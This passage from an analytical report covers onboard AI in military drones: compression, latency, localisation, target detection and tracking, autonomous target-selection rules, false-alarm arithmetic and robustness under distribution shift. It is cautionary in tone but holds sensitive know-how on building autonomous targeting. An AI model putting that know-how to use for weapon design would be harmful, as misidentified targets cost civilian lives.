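| 32-bit, compiled for the chip | 12 ms | 0.29–0.30 J | −0.002 to −0.005 |
| 16-bit, compiled | 6 ms | 0.17–0.18 J | −0.002 to −0.005 |
| 8-bit, compiled | 6 ms | 0.14–0.15 J | −0.021 to −0.039 |

More than half of the time saved came from compiling the model, which means translating it into instructions tailored to the chip. Going from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers then halved the remaining time with almost no loss of accuracy. Without compilation, using 16 bits did not make the model faster.

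The step to 8 bits seems a poor choice here. It saved another 12 to 14 percent of the energy but no time, and the accuracy score fell by about 3 to 5 percent of its original value. However, *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview of this family of detectors, reports that 8-bit YOLO26 models are nearly as accurate as 32-bit ones. The difference may be due to calibration, which the overview lists as a source of lost accuracy in an older model. Until someone tests a detector on its own task, it seems safer to expect a loss like the one Dimitrovski and colleagues measured.

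Storing parameters in 4 bits speeds up a model that writes text, because reading the parameters takes most of the time and smaller parameters are quicker to read. According to ServeTheHome, the Orin chips cannot calculate with numbers smaller than 8 bits, but this matters little because the processor can convert each parameter back to a larger format after reading it. A small detector gains less because it has far less to read and spends more of its time calculating.

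### Pruning: removing parts of the model

Pruning removes the parameters that contribute least to a trained model's output, such as those closest to zero. The developer then usually trains the smaller model further to recover some of the lost accuracy. Light pruning may barely reduce accuracy, but heavy pruning removes parameters that are important to the output.

Halving the number of calculations in a model often doesn't halve the time it takes to run. *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (2026) reports tests of a pruned road-sign detector on an AGX Orin. Pruning shortened the time per image by only 7 percent at 16 bits, and in one 8-bit version it saved no time. A graphics processor carries out thousands of calculations at once, and part of the time is spent starting each layer of the model and moving data, much of which pruning doesn't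 reduce.

Orin chips can skip removed parameters, which are set to zero, only when the zeros follow a regular pattern. If the zeros are scattered at random, the chip multiplies by them anyway. NVIDIA's advertised speeds are for models with the regular pattern. *NVIDIA Unveils the Jetson Orin Nano Super* lists the Orin Nano at 67 trillion operations per second for a suitably pruned model and 33 trillion for an ordinary one, so an unpruned detector gets at most half the advertised speed.

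Wu and colleagues prune the image instead of the model. Their vision-language model divides each image into patches and compares every patch with the words of the instruction. At three points in the processing, it drops the patches that match least, until a quarter remain. If the instruction is to find a blue bag, it can drop most of the sky. They report that the drone navigated as well as it did without pruning. The method has a weakness in unfamiliar surroundings, because it is most likely to discard whatever the instruction doesn't mention.

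### Distillation: a small model that imitates a large one

Distillation trains a new, smaller model, rather than altering an existing one as quantisation and pruning do. The developer shows the same images to a large "teacher" model and a small "student", and adjusts the student until its answers resemble the teacher's. The teacher's answers carry more information than plain labels. A label identifies an image only as a truck, but the teacher might give probabilities of 85 percent for truck, 14 percent for bus and 1 percent for car, from which the student also learns that trucks look more like buses than like cars.

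The distilled model has far fewer parameters and can then be quantised as well. The student is usually somewhat less accurate than the teacher and tends to copy the teacher's mistakes. The accuracy lost to distillation on a drone's computer is harder to estimate than the loss from quantisation. Wu and colleagues list distillation among the usual methods for robots, but the speed-up they report comes from other techniques. They also write that keeping a robot's control stable under heavy compression remains an open problem.

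Large models were used indirectly, to prepare the training data. A model with 32 billion parameters rewrote the flight instructions in more varied language, and another large model checked that the new wording still matched the flight. The models that run on the drone have 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the large ones are not needed on board.

### Training a narrow model on a small dataset

A model needs fewer parameters if it has less to learn. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies generally train small models on small datasets rather than building one model that covers everything.

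The data often comes from the defence ministry. Its Avengers team has built a large collection of combat footage, labelled according to common rules. A drone maker can ask for the part that matches its product, such as footage from a certain altitude or type of camera, and train its model inside the ministry's protected system. The resulting model detects a short list of objects as that drone would see them. The team tests models on separate footage that includes camouflaged vehicles, tanks hidden in bushes and tanks under anti-drone nets.

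CSIS reports that, in the Avengers team's experience, specialised models analyse drone footage much more accurately than a single comprehensive one, but it gives no figures. Wu and colleagues measured a comparable effect in civil navigation. In a simulated outdoor test, Qwen3-VL-4B, one of the models they built on, completed 15 percent of the flights without special training. Gemini 3 Pro, a far larger general model from 2025, completed 32 percent, and their own system completed 78 percent. A small model with the right training clearly beat a big one without it, though some of the lead must come from the software they added around the model, which breaks long tasks into steps and stores a record of what the drone has seen.

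Some tasks remain hard even with narrow training. Dimitrovski and colleagues used the same detector and training method for all four fruits, and it scored 0.87 on strawberries but only 0.50 on apples.

Small models are also quick to replace. Ukrainian engineers retrain theirs often because Russian forces keep changing their decoys and camouflage. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of ground microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, gives a rough idea of the pace, though its task is easier. It takes about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon, and its operators then update all the stations remotely.

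A narrow model can identify only the classes it was trained on. A detector trained on trucks and tanks may miss an ambulance or label it a truck, and quantising the model less aggressively won't help.

### How far the drone flies while the model computes

A drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 1.5 metres if it waits 50 milliseconds for a model's answer, and 90 metres if it waits three seconds.

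The 16-bit fruit detector took 13 to 15 milliseconds per image, including the work before and after the model runs. A drone flying at that speed covers less than half a metre in that time. More accurate detectors tend to be slower, but the extra delay is often acceptable. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) describes a detector for small objects in drone images that takes 41 milliseconds on an Orin Nano. A simpler one takes 24 but scores 4.4 points lower on a scale of 100. At the same flight speed, the drone would travel about half a metre in the extra 17 milliseconds.

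With models this fast, the rest of the system can cause most of the delay. *FlyPose* took about 20 milliseconds to analyse an image, but the images reached the computer about 300 milliseconds after the event because the camera sent them as a compressed video stream. A vehicle moving at 30 metres per second would travel 9 metres before the image arrived and another 0.6 metres during the analysis, so a faster model would make almost no difference.

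A portable jammer protects roughly the last 300 metres of an attack, which a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers in ten seconds. A detector that keeps up with an ordinary camera examines 300 images in that time, so if it loses the target in a few of them, it can find it again in the next. A model that takes three seconds per answer is too slow to steer toward a moving truck, because it produces only three answers in those ten seconds, each based on an image taken 90 metres earlier.

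A small detector suits the job in almost every respect because it fits in a few megabytes, runs on a cheap chip and produces results many times a second. Fielded systems rely on such models for these reasons, and would probably keep using them for the final approach even if larger models became much easier to carry.

### Vision-language models on research drones

Drones have begun to carry larger models, including vision-language models. These can follow an instruction such as "track the person wearing jeans", whereas a detector can find only the classes of object its developers chose. Large models respond slowly, so civil researchers have let them decide where to go and used a faster system to control the flight.

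In Wu and colleagues' system, the vision-language model processes camera images twice a second and outputs a position and a direction. A conventional flight planner, with no learned parts, turns these into a path around obstacles and updates it more than 200 times a second. The drone follows the last instruction while the model computes the next. *GRaD-Nav++* similarly runs its vision-language part only at every tenth step, when the computing time jumps to more than 120 milliseconds, and a much smaller network steers in between. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) uses a single model with 256 million parameters to produce both quick steering commands and slower descriptions of the scene.

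Wu and colleagues tested their drones in homes, offices, parks and shopping districts, with all the computing on board. The drones completed 91 of 101 tasks. In separate tests of 20 flights each, they succeeded 17 times in dim light and 17 times when a person stepped into their path. No failure came from a collision. Most came from misjudging a position, because the model could not reliably pick out the fifth tree in a row, a spoon in a kitchen was too small to recognise, and motion blurred some images. *OnFly* (2026) reports flights on the same type of computer, including one in which the drone had to reach a second-floor platform and stop near a particular person.

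Progress over the past year has been more in ability than in speed. Wu's team built on an earlier system, *VLA-AN* (2025), which completed 67 percent of the flights in a simulated outdoor test. The new system completed 78 percent in the same test. Both papers report that optimisation made the models 7.1 to 9.4 times faster, so the later version seems to have gained little speed.

At two outputs a second, a vehicle moving at 30 metres per second still travels 15 metres between outputs. That rate is tolerable for finding a doorway at walking pace but poor for chasing another vehicle. It also leaves little time for reasoning in words. The 4-billion-parameter model takes 0.062 seconds per token, so it can produce about eight tokens in half a second. A 50-token explanation of what it sees would take about three seconds, close to the 2.76 seconds that Azimi and colleagues measured for an answer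 about a damaged bridge.

Bigger models are still impractical for small drones. *WorldFly* (2026), which predicts future video as well as the drone's next movements, needs 7.81 seconds per step on an A100, a data-centre processor whose memory is about 15 times as fast as an Orin NX's. A drone flying at 30 metres per second would travel 234 metres in that time. The model also occupies 14.6 GB, nearly all the memory an Orin NX has.

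## From camera image to chosen target

A drone that picks its own target needs software that estimates where the drone is, detects objects, follows one of them from image to image, and applies a rule that accepts or rejects what it has found. Only this rule determines whether a human or a machine chose the target. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which draws on interviews with more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts, describes a common design that divides these tasks among several models.

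### Estimating position from the ground below

A drone can match the ground to stored images using only a downward-facing camera and publicly available satellite pictures, according to *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025). *SWA-PF* (2025) describes two basic methods. Template matching compares the camera image with the map pixel by pixel to find the best fit. Feature matching picks out distinctive points, such as roof corners, and looks for the same points on the map.

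Both become less reliable when a place no longer looks the way it did in the stored picture, because of snow, for example, or a different camera angle. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) reduces the problem by matching the layout of buildings. A model marks the buildings in each image, and the software joins the images into one map. It then links neighbouring buildings into triangles, describes each triangle by its angles, its size and the shapes of the buildings at its corners, and searches a public database of building outlines for similar triangles. Each match counts as a vote for a position, and the votes from correct matches cluster in one place among the scattered votes from wrong ones.

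The tests covered seven flights of 0.4 to 3.2 kilometres, at an altitude of about 100 metres. With a search radius of 9 kilometres, the software found the right place every time, with errors of 4 to 38 metres, while the older methods tested for comparison failed every time. At 12 kilometres it succeeded on five of the seven flights, since a larger area contains more groups of buildings that look alike. A drone that has also tracked its own movement rarely needs to search that widely, since that tracking gives its rough position.

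The method needs buildings, and every kind of visual matching needs distinctive features. In *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026), results were good in low-rise districts with small green spaces, but errors in the estimated heading were larger where there was a river.

An error of 40 metres hardly matters when a drone is looking for a village or an oil refinery. It is far too large for hitting a truck, so the drone also has to find the truck in its camera image.

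### Detecting and classifying objects

A detector turns an image into a list of detected objects, each with a box around it, a class such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the model's calculation favours that class more strongly. The score can be read as a probability only if tests have shown that it matches the model's accuracy, so that, for example, about 90% of objects scored 0.9 are classified correctly. That match may not hold in conditions that were not in the model's training or test data.

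Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, showed Euromaidan Press an example of such scores. His software put a percentage above each Russian vehicle in a picture, up to 90 percent in the foreground and lower for vehicles further back. He said the model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty, which seems to refer to these scores rather than to how often the model is right.

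Scores fall with distance because the object covers fewer pixels. Suppose an image is 1,920 pixels wide and the camera has a 60-degree field of view. A 7-metre tank seen from the side is about 39 pixels wide at 300 metres, 12 at one kilometre and 6 at two kilometres. A National Guard programmer who goes by "Jack" told Euromaidan Press that detection quickly becomes unreliable when a target covers only a few pixels. A zoom lens makes the tank cover more pixels but shows less of the surroundings.

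CSIS reports that recognition ranges in Ukraine have grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in the best conditions. It does not say what share of targets was found at those distances, so the ranges are hard to compare with a test result. The increase still matters because a portable jammer cuts a drone off from its pilot at about 300 metres from a tank. If a drone flying at 20 metres per second recognises the tank at one kilometre, the pilot has 35 seconds to confirm the target before the drone gets that close.

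Reports differ on whether software spots targets better than people do. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets in battlefield tests that pilots could spot, and that the models still miss a lot in footage of Russian tanks. Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* (2026) ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator") quotes an account of the opposite, in which the AI detects a target a kilometre away and marks it with a square when the operator may not see it at all. Both accounts could be true, because cameras, models and targets vary so much.

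### Following one object

The simplest kind of tracker stores the patch of the image that the pilot selected and searches the next image for the most similar patch. It doesn't need to identify the object, so the same software can follow a soldier, a bunker or an air-defence launcher.

This works badly when the patch changes, for example when a vehicle drives into shadow or behind trees. The Kyiv Independent reports that The Fourth Law's newer software tries to recognise the object itself. In a demonstration for CSIS, a pilot flipped one switch and a red square appeared around a moving truck. One algorithm then followed the truck while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept correcting the truck's outline.

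When there are several similar objects, a tracker usually predicts where each one will be in the next image and matches each prediction with the nearest box. If two trucks cross paths, the tracker may mistake one for the other. The drone could then hit a truck that the pilot did not choose, even though it was in lock-on mode.

### Where lock-on becomes target selection

The tracker has to start with an object. The pilot chooses that object in lock-on, whereas in target selection the software applies a rule to choose it from the detector's list. The software that detects objects, follows them and steers the drone can be the same in both cases.

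Suppose the list contains a truck with a score of 0.91, a car with 0.88 and a tank with 0.74. A rule might accept trucks and tanks that score at least 0.70, and put tanks first. It would choose the tank, although the truck has a higher score. If the minimum were 0.80, it would choose the truck. People wrote the rule in advance, but nobody looked at these three vehicles and picked one.

Real rankings can use more information. CSIS describes software that uses threat level, distance from friendly forces and the aims of the mission to advise an operator on what to attack first. In early 2025, CSIS found that systems in use in Ukraine were still limited to basic recognition and tracking.

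A rule of this kind is tiny compared with a detector with millions of parameters, and some products already contain most of what the rule needs. DroneLife (2026) describes an American package, Prism SKR, that combines automatic target recognition with a lock-on function for the last phase of an FPV drone's flight. The Fourth Law began with lock-on and was already testing automatic targeting on very cheap hardware when CSIS interviewed it. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told WhoWhatWhy that software can be updated across the battlefield overnight. An update could therefore turn a lock-on drone into one that selects targets, with no change visible from outside.

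Making the result reliable is much harder than adding the rule. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations, but that mass deployment was still far off. In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote that drones with machine vision could memorise and follow a target but could not distinguish targets on their own. A year later, Ukrainian investigators concluded that AI had chosen the final target of a Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia (Tu.no, *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, 2026).

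The US Army has tested what it calls "aided" target recognition, in which software finds possible targets and a soldier decides what to do about them. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, describes trials with small drones at Fort Irwin, California. A drone took off automatically, flew to an area, searched it and sent back the targets it had detected, without further human input. Soldiers normally have to watch the video for long periods to find those targets. A squad leader praised the system, especially the possibility of letting soldiers choose which target to nominate for an attack. The Army's article doesn't report how many targets the drone found or how many false alarms it raised. The Express Tribune's *US Army tests AI-powered targeting system to counter drones in Middle East* (2026) reports that the Army is also testing aided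 recognition against hostile drones, using its existing optical and infrared sensors.

A soldier who performs the last step does not always pick the target. If the operator cannot see what is inside the square, as in Radio Svoboda's quotation, pressing the button amounts to accepting the target the software selected.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of real targets and wrongly flags only 2 percent of other objects. If 1 object in 100 is a real target, most of its alarms are wrong. The numbers are easiest to follow for 10,000 objects:

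| | Real targets | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects the drone sees | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged as targets | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms, or about 32 percent, are correct. There are so many other objects that mistakenly flagging 2 percent of them produces more alarms than detecting nearly all of the real targets.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general formula, for systems that flag people. Call the share of real targets among all objects *π*, the share of them that the detector finds *s*, and the share of other objects that it wrongly flags *q*. The probability that an alarm is right is

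*sπ* / (*sπ* + *q*(1 − *π*)).

The same detector is right in 98 percent of its alarms if half the objects are real targets, in 84 percent if one in ten is, and in less than 5 percent if one in a thousand is. Its reliability therefore depends heavily on where people send it. It might do well over a trench line with no civilian traffic, but it could mostly flag the wrong vehicles over a road that farmers and evacuees also use.

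The formula also shows why a "false positive rate" means little unless we know what it is a share of. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) uses the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are wrong. The detector in the table has a false discovery rate of 68 percent, although it flags only 2 percent of other objects. CSIS puts the false positives of Zvook, Ukraine's network of microphones, at 1.6 percent without defining the term. If this means that 1.6 percent of its alarms are wrong, Zvook is excellent. But if it means that Zvook flags 1.6 percent of harmless sounds, and one sound in 100 comes from a real threat, then about 60 percent of its alarms are false even if it misses nothing. Ukraine mostly turns on radars in response to Zvook's alerts, which suggests that the first reading is closer to the truth.

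A drone can look at an object more than once, which should help, but its errors from one look to the next are not independent. A farm truck that resembles an army truck in one image will usually resemble it in the next, so ten images from the same angle may be little more useful than one. If the errors were independent, and the drone had to flag an object twice before raising an alarm, 96 percent of its alarms would be right.

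### What the confidence threshold trades off

The threshold is the lowest score at which the software treats an object as a target. Raising it reduces false alarms but makes the drone miss more real targets. The table shows how this might work for one detector, again with 100 real targets among 10,000 objects. The middle row repeats the example above, and the other two use invented but plausible rates.

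| Threshold | Real targets found | Real targets missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 990 | 9% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 198 | 32% |
| High | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80% |

Engineers plot this trade-off as an ROC curve, which shows the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) explains that a larger area under the curve means a better detector. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along the curve, while better training or a better camera can raise the whole curve.

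Which threshold is best depends on what an error costs. Let *B* be the benefit of attacking a real target, *H* the harm of attacking something else, and *p* the probability that the object is a real target. An attack does more good than harm on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If the harm of a wrong attack is 19 times the benefit of a right one, *p* must exceed 95 percent. An alarm that is right 32 percent of the time would justify an attack only for someone who thinks the benefit is more than twice the harm. In aided recognition, by contrast, a false alarm wastes a few seconds of a soldier's time, so a low threshold makes sense. A developer who turns an aided system into one that selects targets should therefore raise the threshold, even though the drone will then miss more real targets.

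Someone has to choose the threshold before the flight, either the developer, who can fix it in the software, or the military unit, if the developer leaves it as a setting. Whoever chooses it also decides, perhaps without realizing it, how many wrong attacks are acceptable for each real target found. The actual error rate may differ from the one they chose. In radar, engineers often set a false-alarm probability in advance, and *CT-CFAR A Robust CFAR Detector Based on CLEAN and Truncated Statistics* (2025) distinguishes this setting from the measured rate.

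### What never enters the calculation

The software can use only what the sensors record, what the model learned in training, and what people loaded before launch. A camera image does not show who is inside a closed vehicle. The detector would give a truck the same class and about the same confidence score whether it was carrying ammunition, wounded soldiers or a fleeing family.

Even when a camera can see a target, the image may not be enough to identify it. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that a model can distinguish a tank from a human, but that distinguishing a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, remained unsolved. She partly blamed the training data, which comes mostly from cheap analogue cameras. Better sensors add some information. According to CSIS, the thermal camera on Skydio's X10D can help an operator judge whether a vehicle was recently running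 or has been abandoned. However, heat does not show who was driving the vehicle or why.

A human pilot cannot see inside a truck either, but may know that people were evacuating along that road this morning, or can ask a reconnaissance crew what they saw the truck pick up. Planners can load some of this knowledge in advance, for example by marking areas where the drone must not attack, but they cannot add anything they learn after the link is lost.

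### Ground vehicles and boats

CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to put autonomous navigation into ground vehicles by early 2025. This is harder than in the air partly because the camera sits lower. Objects that look separate from above overlap when seen from a metre or two off the ground, and a hedge or a wall can hide everything behind it. A detector trained on drone footage also needs further training to recognise a tank from the side.

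A ground vehicle also has to judge the surface ahead. Tall grass looks solid but is easy to drive through. Mud can look flat and still stop the vehicle, as happened to one of the remotely steered machines at Lyptsi. An aircraft in open air seldom has this problem, but a ground vehicle can stop and take another look, which a fixed-wing drone cannot.

At sea, a camera 1.5 metres above the water has a horizon only 4.4 kilometres away, compared with about 36 kilometres from a height of 100 metres. Waves tilt the camera and spray covers the lens. Open water also has no landmarks to match with a stored map. Finding a target may be easier than on land, since a warship is large and has little around it, but telling it from a merchant ship at a distance can be difficult.

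### Several vehicles at once

When several vehicles work together, software can also divide the tasks among them. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* describes a system that typically uses one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. A human operator sets the area to search, orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, and can abort the mission. The software then works out when each bomber should act, based on its distance from the target, its battery and its remaining bombs.

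The US Navy has taken a similar step-by-step approach with aircraft that imitate anti-ship missiles. Naval Aviation News' *Navy Demonstrates AI Autonomy on BQM-177A Target* (2025) reports that Shield AI flew two of them in August 2025 and planned another test of how well the aircraft coordinate and how operators direct them.

So far, the typical Ukrainian drone group does little to reduce staffing. Its crew of three (an operator, a planner and a navigator) works out to one person per drone, no better than ordinary FPV flying. The system has also worked in tests with up to 25 drones. If three people could run a group that size, each would be responsible for about eight drones.

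Several drones can also view an object from different sides, which makes their errors less alike than those in a series of images from one camera. The Ukrainian group benefits little from this if both bombers rely on the reconnaissance drone's video. If the software marks a tractor as a tank and the operator approves it, both bombers may attack the tractor, and they keep attacking until the software recognises that it has been destroyed.

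## How reliable onboard models are outside their training conditions

A detector that mistakes one tractor in a hundred for a tank in summer may mistake many more in snow, from another altitude or through another camera. Engineers call this difference between training and operating conditions a distribution shift. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) lists changes in the weather, the surroundings and the appearance of objects as common causes. Military detectors are especially vulnerable because large and varied collections of military images are expensive or impossible to obtain.

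A model makes more errors when conditions differ from those in training because it learns whatever happens to separate the classes in its training images. If nearly all the tanks in those images stand in mud, mud may raise the score for "tank", and a tank on asphalt may score too low. An error rate measured in one set of conditions is therefore a poor predictor of the error rate in another.

### How much accuracy falls

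The clearest aerial test comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a vehicle detector on three collections of thermal drone images, mostly taken from 80 to 120 metres up. They scored it by mean average precision, the same kind of score as in the fruit tests but on a scale of 100. (A score of 50 does not mean that the detector found half the vehicles.)

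The detector scored 63.3 on new images from the three collections it was trained on, 50.8 on a fourth collection with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on a fifth, which was filmed from only 5 to 20 metres with a different camera.

Some collections are harder than others, so the fall from 63.3 to 25.6 isn't all due to the shift. A better comparison is with the same detector after it had also trained on images from the new collection. It then scored 67.5 on the fourth collection and 52.3 on the fifth. Compared with those scores, unfamiliar conditions lowered the detector's score by about a quarter in the mild case and about half in the severe one. The vehicles looked larger in the low-altitude images, which should have made them easier to find, so the loss isn't due to a shortage of pixels.

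Altitude also affects accuracy in other tasks. *TDBench* (2025) tested vision-language models on simulated images from 5 to 150 metres. Accuracy generally fell with height, but it peaked at 5 metres for bicycles and motorcycles, 10 for cars and 15 for trucks and buses. *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026) tested software on matching a target seen from a drone with the same target seen from the ground, which is harder than detection. The software's first guess was right 36 percent of the time when the drone flew at 10 metres, but only 16 percent at 15 metres.

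Camouflage changes how a vehicle looks, which can make a detector trained without it less reliable. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. In tests on seven of those types, it scored 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. Branches and other foliage lowered the score most (to 54.1), followed by netting (60.4). Fabrics that hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor lowered it least (75.4), probably because they leave the vehicle's outline intact.

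The vehicles were usually still easy to see in these close-up photographs from the ground, and the detector mostly had trouble telling one type from another. The loss could be quite different in aerial images, where finding the vehicle is already difficult.

### Whether newer models are more robust

Developers usually report better scores for new detectors than for their predecessors. TNO and partners from the European arms industry tested whether newer models also cope better with unfamiliar conditions (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*). They ran eight families of detectors on military footage that had never been public, so none of the models could have trained on it. The aerial footage came from a military site in France and the ground-level footage from Norway, partly in snow.

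The table gives scores for finding people and vehicles. These tests allowed more error in the position of the box than the TNO tests above. "Extra training" means further training on VisDrone, a collection of civilian drone images from Chinese cities.

| Detector | From the air | From the air, with extra training | From the ground | From the ground, with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (2020) | 15.4 | 18.5 | 22.6 | 13.1 |
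| YOLO11 | 13.3 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 10.6 |
| YOLO-World | 15.8 | 19.2 | 28.3 | 14.6 |
| D-FINE | 16.9 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| RT-DETR (medium size) | 17.5 | 27.1 | 26.9 | 18.9 |

YOLO11 beat the much older YOLOv5 on images taken from the ground but not on images taken from the air. This is probably because both were trained on everyday photographs, which people mostly take from the ground, and the newer model had become better at that kind of image. *SimD3* (2026) reports a similar result for detecting small, distant drones, where YOLOv5 remained highly competitive with versions up to YOLOv12.

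A model's design mattered more than its age. D-FINE and RT-DETR are transformers, a type of network that relates each part of an image to all the others. After the extra training, they scored 23.4 and 27.1 on aerial images, while no YOLO model scored above 19.2. Larger models also tended to beat smaller ones, which is a disadvantage for cheap drones with limited computing power.

All the scores are low, but they slightly understate how well the detectors worked. A model's box occasionally left out a tank's gun barrel that the human labellers had included, so a useful detection could count as an error. Even so, no model scored above 10 on small objects seen from the air under the stricter scoring.

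The comparison did not include the more recent YOLO26 or large vision-language models, so the newest models may do better. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that even large foundation models, which are trained on very broad data, lose accuracy on unfamiliar images, especially in specialised fields. Some newer designs are more robust, but a developer can't assume that the next version will be.

### What makes a model more robust

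Training on images from the new conditions was the most effective remedy in these studies. In Eker and colleagues' low-altitude test, adding about a thousand such images doubled the detector's score. The detector did not get worse at its original task, apparently because the old images stayed in the training set. YOLO11, by contrast, lost more than half of its ground-level score after extra training on aerial images alone.

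This gives a rough idea of what frequent retraining can achieve. Retraining is difficult because somebody has to fly in the new conditions, collect images and label them before the model can learn from them.

Developers can partly replace those images with artificial ones. Eker and colleagues took ordinary colour images from the new setting and either converted them to grey or used a generative model to turn them into imitation thermal images. Stein and colleagues used a generative model to add camouflage to their photographs, and compared this with drawing black bars across the vehicles. The last column of the table shows how much of the loss each method recovered.

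| Added training images | Score before | Score after | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low altitude: grey versions of colour images | 25.6 | 33.7 | 30% |
| Low altitude: grey and imitation thermal images | 25.6 | 41.6 | 60% |
| Low altitude: real thermal images | 25.6 | 52.3 | 100% (by definition) |
| Camouflage: black bars | 56.8 | 62.6 | 19% |
| Camouflage: imitation camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 | 44% |

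Poor imitations can fail to help the detector or even make it worse. One generative model in the thermal tests sometimes moved the vehicles while changing their appearance, so the labels no longer matched and the detector performed worse than before. The model that best imitated foliage and netting could not reproduce the special fabrics from a written description, and adding its attempts to the training data did not improve the detector's performance on those fabrics.

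Simulation offers more control. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) re-renders simulated footage of drones in other seasons and weather, keeping the scenery, cameras and flight paths the same, so any change in a detector's score must come from the season or weather. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which training on bad-weather images generally worked better than cleaning up each image before detection. Training this way also suits drones because the extra work happens before take-off.

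Broad pretraining helped less than one might expect. The detector in the thermal tests had a backbone (the part that extracts features from an image) pretrained on a large general collection, but it still lost half its attainable score at low altitude. YOLO-World was trained on more varied images than YOLOv5 but scored only 0.4 points higher on images taken from the air.

Thermal cameras can show a warm vehicle at night, when an ordinary camera may show nothing, but they don't protect the model that interprets the image from distribution shift. A vehicle's thermal appearance depends on whether its engine has been running and on the weather earlier in the day. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* reports that only 3 percent of a detector's alarms were wrong on a dataset it had trained on, but 76 percent were wrong when the training and test data came from different datasets. The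 targets were drones in the sky, so these percentages don't apply to trucks.

### Decoys and deliberate deception

Russian and Ukrainian forces deliberately try to deceive the enemy with inflatable tanks, fake artillery and camouflage. A CSIS study found that AI can identify some decoys by picking up subtle differences that a human observer might miss. But the same study lists decoys among the main obstacles to automatic target recognition, because they confuse both algorithms and human operators.

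Both findings can be true. A model can learn to recognise a type of decoy if its training images include enough examples, but a new type is a new distribution shift, deliberately designed to cause errors. CSIS doesn't say how many decoys the software catches, or how many real vehicles it rejects as fakes. The second number matters as much as the first, because a model that rejects suspected decoys more readily may also ignore real tanks.

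The errors also differ in how much harm they do. A drone that hits an inflatable tank is wasted, but one that misidentifies a tractor as a tank may kill the driver. A single accuracy score gives both errors the same weight.

### Whether compression costs robustness

Cheap drones need small models, usually with fewer bits per parameter, and this compression could further reduce accuracy outside training conditions. In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) tested five sizes of the YOLO12 detector on everyday photographs with added noise, blur and other defects.

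Converting the models from 32 bits to 8 lowered their scores on clean images by 3 to 7 points. Adding moderate noise reduced the smallest model's score by 59 percent at 32 bits and 61 percent at 8 bits, and the largest model's by 27 and 35 percent. Blur usually affected the 8-bit models about as much as the others, and the 16-bit models had practically no extra loss in any test.

Model size mattered much more than the number of bits. At 32 bits, the largest model scored about 40 on noisy images, which is what the smallest model scored on clean ones.

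Storing parameters in 4 bits is riskier. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) measured this with models that name the main object in a picture. On clean images, one model was right 79.9 percent of the time at full precision and 78.9 percent at 4 bits. With severely altered contrast, the full-precision model fell to 39.5 percent and the 4-bit one to 33.8. The gap grew from about 1 point to 5.6, which a test on clean images would have missed. A small correction that the team trained separately recovered 2.7 points.

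This was the worst case they reported, and the altered contrast alone caused a drop of about 40 points. Compression reduces robustness, but in these tests it added a modest loss to a much larger one. A cheap drone is probably limited more by having to use a small model than by compressing it.

### Whether confidence scores stay accurate

Lower accuracy would be less dangerous if the model's confidence fell with it, because the software could then reject doubtful targets. This requires a calibrated model, meaning one whose confidence scores match how often it is right.

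*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that a model's confidence scores often stop matching its actual accuracy when conditions differ from those in training. Scores can become too high or too low, and the error can vary with the class and size of the object. Suppose a developer allows attacks only on objects that score at least 0.95, expecting no more than 5 wrong attacks in 100. If in fog only 70 percent of those objects are real targets, 30 attacks in 100 will be wrong, and the onboard scores will look the same as before.

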